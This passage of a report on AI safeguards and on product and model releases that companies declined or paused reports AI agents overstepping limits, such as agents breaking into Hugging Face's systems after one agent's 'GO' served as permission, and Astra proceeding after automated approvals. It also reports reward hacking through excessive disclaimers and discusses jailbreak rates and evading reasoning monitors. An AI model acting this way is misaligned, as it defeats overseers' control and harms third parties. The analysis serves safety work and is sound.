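This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request that the model reliably refuses gains almost nothing, but someone who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. The 91.5% is an average over prompts that people or programs wrote to defeat a model, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. The comparison with Sol may also favor Astra because, according to OpenAI's system card, the company designs prompts of this kind to break earlier models.

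Refusals are also only one layer of defense. OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model, applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky and looks for abuse afterward. Its announcement doesn't include a success rate for all the layers together. If the added layers stopped a hypothetical 95% of the attempts that got past the refusals, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would fall from 83% to about 8%. However, a trick that works against the model may also work against the classifier.

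Some tests already measure repeated attempts. The system card describes one in which Astra succeeds only if it withstands every attack in a series. It also reports an estimate by Gray Swan, a security testing company, that malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads would succeed within fifteen attempts in 8.5% of cases. The refusal figure is also 8.5%, but it covers a single attempt, so Gray Swan's estimate describes a much stronger defense against a different attack.

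It is even harder to verify that a model will behave well when nobody is attacking it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby. Sol attacked those targets about 55% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then tested Astra in a different simulation, where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

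Models can also recognize tests. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

A safety team should put little trust in a safeguard until someone outside the project has tested it with every layer running and a realistic number of attempts to defeat it. Nobody can run those tests for a capability that doesn't exist yet, but the team can ask whether anyone knows how to design them. A project that depends on a safeguard nobody knows how to test is a good candidate for a hold.

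### Leaving data out of training

A developer can partly avoid building a capability by leaving certain data out of training. This still offers some protection if someone steals the model, when most other safeguards are gone.

The best-known biological example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

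Evo 2 still had some ability to work with viruses despite the exclusion. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, the largest version of Evo 2 classified viruses about as well as models designed for viral data. A second model also did well despite being trained on no viral sequences. The likely reason is that animals and other hosts carry remnants of old viral infections in their DNA. This result shows that related data can supply part of what a developer leaves out, but it doesn't make the exclusion pointless, because classifying viruses is far from designing one.

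Further training can also restore some of the lost capability. Some of the researchers who made the data proposal fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, and the model became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so the experiment can't show how much of the original loss was recovered. Their own experiments with protein models included an unfiltered model for comparison, and further training restored nearly all of the loss.

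Exclusion holds up better in language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms related to biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A gentler version used a second model to identify and keep harmless documents during the last stage of training. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

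Ten thousand training steps still take little compute. Attackers may have more trouble finding the right text to train on. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 24,000 documents from a larger set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. The difficulty of finding data doesn't protect protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

The method also has limits that more filtering won't remove. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It probably wouldn't work for an emergent skill such as finding software flaws either.

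A model regains the lost ability when it is given the missing data, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data. They sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
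| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| 3 | What helps viruses that infect people to spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| 4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones |

Level 0 data would stay open to everyone. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer and take away only checked results. Researchers could not export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Officials would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

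The proposal focuses on new data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public. It also assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous to share than its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would have to be revised if such models became common.

A result from Maiwald and colleagues supports leaving data out of training. When they excluded only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, so a model didn't simply learn about the missing viruses from the others. For the virus model described at the start, leaving out existing sequences would slow an attacker only slightly, but keeping new laboratory measurements private could matter much more.

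### Reasoning that people can't read

Some capabilities are dangerous mainly because they weaken safeguards. For example, if a model stops writing out its reasoning, the company can no longer justify going ahead by citing monitors that read that reasoning.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, noted that reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what they had done in the Hugging Face case (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only what it does.

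Companies may also need readable reasoning to make safety cases for future models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case based on monitoring models' reasoning works only if models keep reasoning in a form that people can monitor, or if developers can train another model to translate that reasoning.

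Kahn reports that OpenAI built part of Astra with recurrent depth, a technique in which the model passes its internal numbers through the same group of layers several times before writing the next piece of text. Studies have found that this can match an ordinary design with 50% to 90% less computing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

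Sebastian Raschka thinks people alarmed by the method partly misunderstand it. Repeating layers adds hidden computation before each word, but so does making an ordinary model larger, and neither stops the model from writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's measurements partly fit this view. The company is "quite confident" that the new architecture does not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The drop in monitorability came mostly from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor would need.

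This doesn't make the drop less worrying. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions for writing their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When asked not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text, so for now the danger may be limited to tasks it can do with little written reasoning. That range is growing quickly. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

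Companies could arguably manage without readable reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI also expects very destructive actions to be easy to notice. A model that deliberately does badly at safety research is harder to catch, because this looks like an honest failure from the outside. Readable reasoning is most valuable for detecting that kind of misbehavior, and a developer that gave it up would need another way to do so.

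A team that sets a limit on lost monitorability also needs a way to measure it. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't specify the limit. One proposed measure, from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), scores whether reasoning is legible and whether it covers the steps that matter. Another, from Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, estimates how much step-by-step thinking a design allows between written words, which a team could calculate before training begins. OpenAI has also proposed a shared monitorability test.

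### Full autonomy

Letting an agent work without human control weakens a different safeguard, the chance for a person to step in. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risks to people rise as they hand over more control. This was the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They object to systems that can write and run their own code without human limits, but accept that agents under partial human control can be worthwhile.

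During the incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent wrote "GO" on the shared message board, and the first treated this as permission. A person asked to approve the same step would very likely have refused.

OpenAI tested agents on simulated office work with opportunities to leak data, make unauthorized purchases or cause other unintended harm. A rule requiring the user's approval for important actions reduced the share of cases in which Sol caused such an outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%. The rule made little difference for Astra, whose rate went from 3.4% to 3.0%.

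Better training may not make human approval less necessary. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking simulation, Astra often asked for permission and then sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. An approval rule is more dependable if the software blocks the action until a person answers, because the rule then doesn't depend on whether the model waits.

People are also too slow to approve thousands of actions an hour with any care, and OpenAI is working toward monitors that would shut down severe cases automatically. Human control of a fast agent may have to mean setting its limits in advance, approving the few irreversible actions, and always being able to stop it.

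The ability to work alone for a long time is an emergent skill, but the company separately decides what an agent may do. A safety team can therefore recommend that the company not build a product in which agents give themselves new access, start further agents without limit or keep running when nobody can stop them.

### The case for building anyway

Supporters of building say that safeguards improve through use. A company that waits for perfect safeguards may never learn which ones it needs. Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems, studies what people do with them and refines the protections. The rise from 59% to 91.5% is evidence for this, because jailbreaks found in earlier testing helped the company prepare Astra.

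Adding safeguards later works when early failures are small, visible and reversible. But OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were inside another company's servers, and a developer that publishes weights can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Capabilities also grow between releases. Astra refuses more often than Sol, but a successful jailbreak of Astra gives the attacker help from a much more capable model.

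In computer security, probably the best argument for building a dangerous capability is that defenders need it too. While OpenAI was testing Astra on known flaws in browser software, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI is now disclosing them to the software's maintainers. If the company had declined to build the model, those flaws might have stayed open until an attacker found them.

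The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers generally have the advantage. It gives the example of a deadly pathogen released on purpose, where an advanced model might help design a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready. Engineers can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, so the argument that a capability will help defenders is much stronger for finding software flaws than for designing viruses.

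Even in computer security, this argument mainly supports giving defenders access first. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced security abilities before expanding access for defensive work. That plan still depends on preventing theft of the weights, so a team could support it while opposing publication of the model.

The last reply is that safety research needs strong models. Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, and OpenAI used Sol to judge how easy Astra was to monitor. Some dangers may also appear only in capable systems. Researchers could not have learned from a small model how agents with separate tasks would organize an attack together.

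Much useful research doesn't need a frontier model. O'Brien, Maiwald and their colleagues learned a good deal from small models. A team can ask for the smallest model that would answer the research question. It should also be wary of assurances that a model is only for research, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also only for research.

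## Products and features that companies declined to build

Several companies have declined to build AI products that they could probably have sold. Most of these products were much simpler than frontier models, and enough time has passed to see what competitors did and whether the companies reversed their decisions.

Few of these companies declined to build in the strict sense. Google had a working face recognition system before it chose not to release it, and Apple had designed and announced its photo scanner before dropping it. A company with a finished system can reverse its decision much more easily than one that never started.

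### Naming strangers from photographs

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that the company had built face recognition and withheld it. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He later told an audience at the University of Minnesota that the system could take pictures of a room and name the people in it, the Star Tribune reported. It had a 50% chance of recognizing someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online.

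Schmidt's reasons varied. At the conference he talked about privacy. IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) records that earlier that month he had said popularizing face recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. That is partly a worry about Google's own business. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on the technology, mentioned another reason in *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023), which was that a dictator might use it.

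Google largely kept its word on face recognition, though the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog put little trust in Schmidt's statements. In 2013 it refused to approve face recognition apps for Google Glass, its early smart glasses. In December 2018 its cloud business said it would not sell a general-purpose face recognition service before "working through important technology and policy questions" (SC Media, *Google commits to not selling general purpose facial recognition product*). Google didn't say what would count as answering those questions, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had met the conditions for ending the hold. The American Civil Liberties Union (2018) called the decision a strong first step. An article on Magzter pointed out that Amazon was already selling face recognition to customers including American police.

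Facebook also had a working version. In early 2017, an engineer with a phone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap turned to a colleague, and two seconds later the phone spoke the man's name. The New York Times' *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn't Dare Release* describes this demonstration and notes that such a tool would greatly help people with poor sight or face blindness. But Facebook was already facing a lawsuit in Illinois over software that recognized friends in photos, which eventually cost it $650 million. Six years after the demonstration, the company had not released the product, according to a Times passage reproduced in Schneier's *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (2023).

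Smaller companies eventually offered what Google and Facebook had withheld. Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes, a website that searches for other photos of the same face, in 2017. Clearview AI, a New York startup, collected photos from the public internet and sold police an app that linked a face to a name. Hill told an audience at UVA Law that Clearview had 3 billion faces when she discovered it in 2019 and 40 billion by the time she spoke. Hornyak notes that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it by early 2020, by the company's own count. Hill calls Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage" because it was willing to release a tool that larger companies had not dared to release.

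About six years passed between Schmidt's statement and PimEyes, and about eight before Hill found Clearview. Google's restraint probably doesn't explain the whole delay, since free software and a much larger supply of online photos had made such tools easier to build by then. The restraint also meant forgoing benefits. Hill describes an investigator who used Clearview to trace a man in a child abuse image after it found him in the background of someone's Instagram photo. But Hornyak recounts how police in Michigan held Robert Williams for nearly thirty hours after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifting suspect.

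Meta, formerly Facebook, has come closest to reversing its decision. Computer Weekly reports that in 2021 the company discussed putting face recognition on its smart glasses and decided against it. IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities* reports that Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, told staff the same year that being able to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate it with the public.

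In February 2026 the Times reported that Meta planned to add the feature after all, perhaps that year. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to stop it. US senators objected, in a letter posted on Senator Markey's website, that wearers could identify people without their knowledge or consent. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta scrap the plan. Meta replied that its competitors offered such a product and it did not, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code*.

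By then Meta had already put much of the system on people's phones. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published on June 4, revealed that the company had added it to the glasses' companion app, which was installed on more than 50 million phones. The feature, which Meta had never switched on, would have checked faces against a database on the phone and kept cropped pictures of anyone it didn't recognize. Meta removed nearly all the code the day after the article appeared. It called the feature "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

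Cox (2026) reported in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* that the patent office published a Meta patent in August for glasses that would recognize people and assemble video highlights of an evening. A patent doesn't commit a company to a product, but Meta clearly kept working on a capability it had decided not to release, and the 2021 decision did little to limit that work.

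### Police body cameras

Axon makes the Taser and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board, whose members came to include computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. The board could advise but could not approve or block a product.

Civil liberties groups immediately asked the board to rule out live face recognition on body cameras, calling it "categorically unethical" in a letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018). Their main objection was that it threatened people's rights, because those who know that police cameras can identify them may stay away from protests. They added that the technology would never be perfectly accurate.

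The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded, mostly on grounds of accuracy, that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. The board said that nobody should deploy the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It left open whether this use could ever be ethical, and said it would return to the question if the technology met those conditions.

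The board also set a rule that developers should first show evidence that a face recognition product would bring a benefit, and that until they do, there is no need to discuss its drawbacks. The same rule would help an AI safety team, because reviewers would not have to prove that a product is harmful when nobody has shown that it is useful.

Axon's AI ethics board asked the company not to proceed with developing face matching products. Axon accepted the advice, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, but chief executive Rick Smith promised only that Axon would not sell such products on its body cameras "at this time". *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports that he said research would continue. Axon meanwhile worked on software that finds faces in order to blur them before police publish a video, which the board endorsed,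 according to Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras*.

In 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Opponents argued that the plan would require constant surveillance, harm communities that police already watch too closely, and have no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Smith paused the project, but board chair Barry Friedman and seven other members resigned, according to the Associated Press. Brinc, a startup that makes drones for police, had earlier shown a Taser-armed drone in a promotional video, which its founder later disowned.

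In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras in Edmonton, Canada. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes it as the first such test of Axon's cameras by any police force. About 50 officers took part. The software looked for roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists. Staff reviewed the matches later at the station, so officers on patrol did not receive them.

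Smith told the Associated Press that the technology had become much more accurate and that the trial was research, not a product launch. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. By Axon's account, then, the technology had not met the board's condition of equal performance. Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations and criticized the company for going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

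Axon changed course even though no rival forced it to. Motorola Solutions, its closest competitor, told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to body cameras but had chosen not to use it for proactively identifying people. Axon had continued its own research, and better software could resolve the board's main objection. A safety team that objects to a product partly because of its accuracy should therefore state whether it would still object if the product worked perfectly.

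### Guessing emotions and creditworthiness

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire software designed to infer a person's emotions from a photograph of their face, along with tools for guessing attributes such as age and gender. It closed the tools to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts inside and outside the company had raised privacy concerns, pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubted that the inferences would carry over across regions and groups of people. In 2019, a team led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett had published a large research review that supported the scientific objection. The team found that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what someone feels. People often scowl when they are concentrating,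 for example, and many angry people don't scowl.

This objection is harder to overcome than Axon's accuracy problem, because better cameras and more training data won't help much if the same expression can accompany several different feelings. Microsoft did make an exception for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It also kept some other face recognition services but required customers to apply and explain how they would use them.

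Amazon continued to offer emotion labels in its competing service. Since February 2025, European law has gone further than Microsoft by banning systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses. A company that wanted to follow Microsoft today would have to do more than retire a dedicated tool, because general models that interpret images can also be used to guess a person's mood.

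Reuters reported in September 2021 that a panel of senior Google executives had held back new services for reading emotions because people in different cultures express feelings differently.

Reuters also described a previously unreported refusal by Google. In 2020 a financial company asked Google's cloud business for help in using AI to decide whom to lend money to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers unanimously rejected the idea because a system that learned from past lending decisions could repeat past discrimination, including by race and gender.

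Google's committee had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year, so it adopted a policy of declining all work on creditworthiness until someone resolved the problem. With such a policy, reviewers don't have to repeat the argument with every new client, and sales staff know not to pursue these deals. But other companies, such as the American lender Upstart, were already using machine learning to assess borrowers, so Google's refusal did little to protect applicants.

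The case against Google's involvement was also weaker than the case against emotion recognition. Human loan officers discriminate too, and a well-tested model might treat applicants more fairly, but Google's reviewers had reason to doubt that the company could build one. Their refusal would have been more useful if it had specified which tests a model would need to pass.

### Apple's photo scanner

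In August 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that people were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The user's phone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of images that child protection groups had identified. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review them and could report the user. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year.

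Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected within days that a government could demand that Apple add pictures of a banned flag or a political leader, because the phone could not check what the fingerprints represented. Apple replied it would refuse any such demand. Researchers also found that they could create harmless images with the same fingerprint as a different image, although Apple said other checks would catch these.

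Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Instead, it expanded a feature that warns children about nude images without reporting anyone, and it let users encrypt most of their iCloud data so that even Apple could not read it. In 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, demanded an explanation. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple privacy executive, replied that scanning everyone's private files would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also said that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance for other kinds.

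That was essentially the critics' argument from 2021. The technology had changed little, but Apple no longer believed that its promise to resist governments was a sufficient safeguard. For a safety team, this is the most instructive of the product cases. The scanner could have worked exactly as intended and still been dangerous, because a later government might have forced Apple to use it differently.

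Declining had a serious downside. Google and Meta scan for abuse images on their own servers. In 2023 Apple sent 267 reports of suspected abuse to the American clearinghouse for such material, compared with about 1.5 million from Google and more than 30 million from Meta. The services differ, and many reports concern copies of the same images, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain. In December 2024 people whose abuse appears in such images sued Apple for failing to detect the images. Apple kept to its decision. A full assessment of that decision has to consider the people in the images as well as the users whose privacy it protects.

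### Adult chatbots and AI that seems conscious

OpenAI faced a similar decision about adult content, but it began by announcing the feature. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults starting that December, which he presented as part of treating adults like adults. OpenAI first moved the launch to early 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's outside advisers on mental health and well-being had opposed the plan at a meeting in January. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get access. At one stage, the company's age-estimation system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

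Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely and wanted to study the long-term effects first. Concerns among staff and investors also contributed. Elon Musk's xAI had already released a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, so adults who wanted such a product could find one elsewhere. OpenAI's decision still mattered because many teenagers already used ChatGPT for homework and advice.

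A more accurate age check would weaken the objection about children, because that objection concerns a safeguard. Emotional dependence among adults is a reason not to build the product at all. A safety team that opposes such a product should present the two objections separately, or executives may assume that a better age check resolves both.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in October 2025 that his company would not offer erotica. In an essay that August, he had argued more broadly that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. Such a system might speak fluently about its feelings, remember its past with a user, pursue its own goals and claim to suffer. Suleyman thought developers could soon combine these features using existing or near-term technology.

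His argument does not depend on whether the system would actually be conscious. If it seemed conscious enough, many people would believe it was. Some would form unhealthy attachments, and others would campaign for AI systems to have legal rights, which he thought would distract from the needs of people and animals. He also argued that such a system would not arise by accident, because someone would have to assemble its parts. Companies could therefore decline to build one and instead design assistants that always present themselves as AI.

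Anthropic took a different approach that same month and let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. It said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and described the change as an easy precaution in case they did. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a research group that studies AI welfare, told TechCrunch that people could protect users from delusions about AI and investigate AI welfare at the same time.

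In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch wrote that millions of users will probably mistake imitation for consciousness, but that AI might also develop an unfamiliar kind of consciousness that nobody yet knows how to recognize. He warned that efforts to correct the mistake could make people dismiss this possibility. For instance, if a company trained its models never to mention inner experience, their silence would not be evidence about whether they had any.

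Suleyman is also only partly right that nobody would build such a system by accident. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model may do the same unless its developer trains it not to. Memory, a consistent personality and a companion's habit of begging the user to stay are easier to leave out, because product teams choose them. His proposal is most convincing about those choices, and less convincing as a reason to avoid research on whether AI systems could have experiences.

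### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Most refusals deal with one product at a time. Google tried to settle a whole class of them in advance. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which Google was helping to analyze drone footage. The company decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles that included four kinds of application it would not pursue:

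- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The entry on weapons was the clearest. The others left a lot to Google's judgment, since people disagree about what counts as overall harm or an accepted norm of surveillance. Google also said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Other companies continued the work on Maven, including Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments.

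Google removed the list in February 2025, after nearly seven years. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave their reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead AI development, guided by values such as freedom and human rights. They also said companies and governments that shared those values should work together, including on national security.

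The new principles still refer to human rights and international law, but they replace a fixed limit with a case-by-case judgment by Google of whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. This approach has some merit, because a project to defend soldiers from drones might have been hard to judge under the old wording. But employees who object to a weapons project can no longer point to a public promise that rules it out. Manyika and Hassabis justified the change mainly by citing competition, which had little to do with whether the original limits were right.

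### Which objections last

Objections based on rights don't depend on how well the technology works. Someone trying to attend a protest anonymously would be worse off if face recognition never made a mistake. Companies can still abandon such objections, as Google did when it dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, but they can't claim that better engineering has resolved them.

The objection that the science is unreliable is easier to demonstrate, which makes it persuasive inside a company. It is more likely to last if the problem lies in the idea behind the software than in the software itself. Objections about harm to particular groups also vary in how long they last. Better data may remove a difference in accuracy, but it won't help people whom police already stop too often. Misuse by later governments is the hardest to test in advance, and the company needs to consider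 what a government could force it to do with the system as well as what it intends to do itself.

These reasons often stem from legal risk. Hill said Facebook had been interested in offering face recognition on glasses but was a little afraid it might be illegal. A company that declines to build something because of a law may change its mind if the law changes or enforcement weakens, and the memo about launching Meta's glasses suggests that staff were watching for such an opportunity. According to The Next Web, the memo reportedly described a "dynamic political environment" in which critics would be busy with other concerns.

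These cases are also a biased sample. Companies rarely announce that they have rejected a project, and clients who are turned down have little reason to publicize it. Axon's board members signed agreements to keep a technology confidential if the company never brought it to market. Outsiders are therefore least likely to hear about the refusals that succeeded, while leaks and reversals make news. Companies also like to publicize refusals that make a competitor look bad. For these reasons, the share of decisions in the table that held is weak evidence of how often such decisions hold in general.

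| Decision | Who objected, and the main ground | What competitors did | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds face identification, 2011 and 2018 | Senior executives; privacy and misuse by governments | PimEyes started in 2017 and Hill found Clearview in 2019; Amazon was selling to police by 2018 | Largely |
| Meta keeps face identification off its glasses, 2021 | Privacy groups and some executives; privacy and legal risk | Clearview and PimEyes were already available | In doubt: Meta shipped inactive code and removed it in June 2026 |
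| Axon declines face matching on body cameras, 2019 | Outside ethics board; unreliable and unequal accuracy | Motorola also held back | For six years, until the Edmonton trial |
| Axon pauses Taser drones, 2022 | Majority of the ethics board; surveillance and harm to heavily policed communities | Brinc had shown a similar idea and disowned it | Paused as the board members resigned |
| Google rejects a lending project, 2020 | Internal committee; discrimination | Upstart and others already used AI in lending | Reuters reported no reversal by September 2021 |
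| Microsoft retires emotion recognition, 2022 | Inside and outside experts; weak science and privacy | Amazon kept a similar tool | Yes, with an exception for blind users |
| Apple drops photo scanning, 2022 | Security researchers and civil liberties groups; misuse by governments | Google and Meta scanned on their servers | Yes, despite a lawsuit |
| OpenAI shelves adult content, 2026 | Outside advisers, staff and investors; harm to children and dependent users | xAI already offered a flirtatious companion | Shelved in March 2026 with no new date |
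| Google rules out weapons and some surveillance, 2018 | Employees; human rights and harm to people | Palantir and others worked on Maven | No: Google removed the list in February 2025 |

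## Frontier models that developers paused or held back

The products that companies turned down were mostly single features. A developer worried about one ability of a frontier model usually has to delay everything else the model can do, so it gives up far more. Developers have still done this several times, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons. In all the well-known cases, developers held a model back or limited who could use it, but did not permanently refuse to build it.

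### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose writing could sometimes pass for a person's. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and looked for signs of abuse in between. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some complained that outsiders couldn't check its results.

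OpenAI had described how it built GPT-2 well enough for others to follow its method. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model of the same size that could write and detect fake news. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of GPT-2, which they said had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

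The outcome doesn't show whether the danger was always small or nine months gave people time to prepare. Staged release was still sensible for open weights, because OpenAI could watch what people did with a weaker version before publishing a stronger one that it could never recall.

Anthropic first held back a model in 2022, with much less publicity. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic later explained that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

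Anthropic and OpenAI held back their models for different reasons. Anthropic worried about setting off a race, but withholding Claude could do little to prevent one once ChatGPT was public. OpenAI worried about misuse, and a second copy of GPT-2 on the internet did not make misuse less likely. A safety team that recommends a hold should say which kind of reason it has, because a competitor's release may remove the concern about a race but not the concern about misuse.

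### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in the model's ability to attack software. Anthropic described "a striking leap" in the model's test scores over Opus 4.6. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

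Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. This was a safeguard rather than a decision not to build the model, which already existed and was being used by Anthropic's own staff. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a document the company published in August, recounts that a few contractors got around the limit by finding a way to get a key to the model and talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

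Anthropic had also interrupted work on the model earlier, after noticing in February that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what the task was meant to teach. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to an earlier saved copy and changed the training tasks before continuing.

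The company lost only three days because it had a saved copy from before the problem and was checking the model's behavior during training. A safety team can ask for both in advance, since a project leader can be persuaded to give up three days much more easily than three months.

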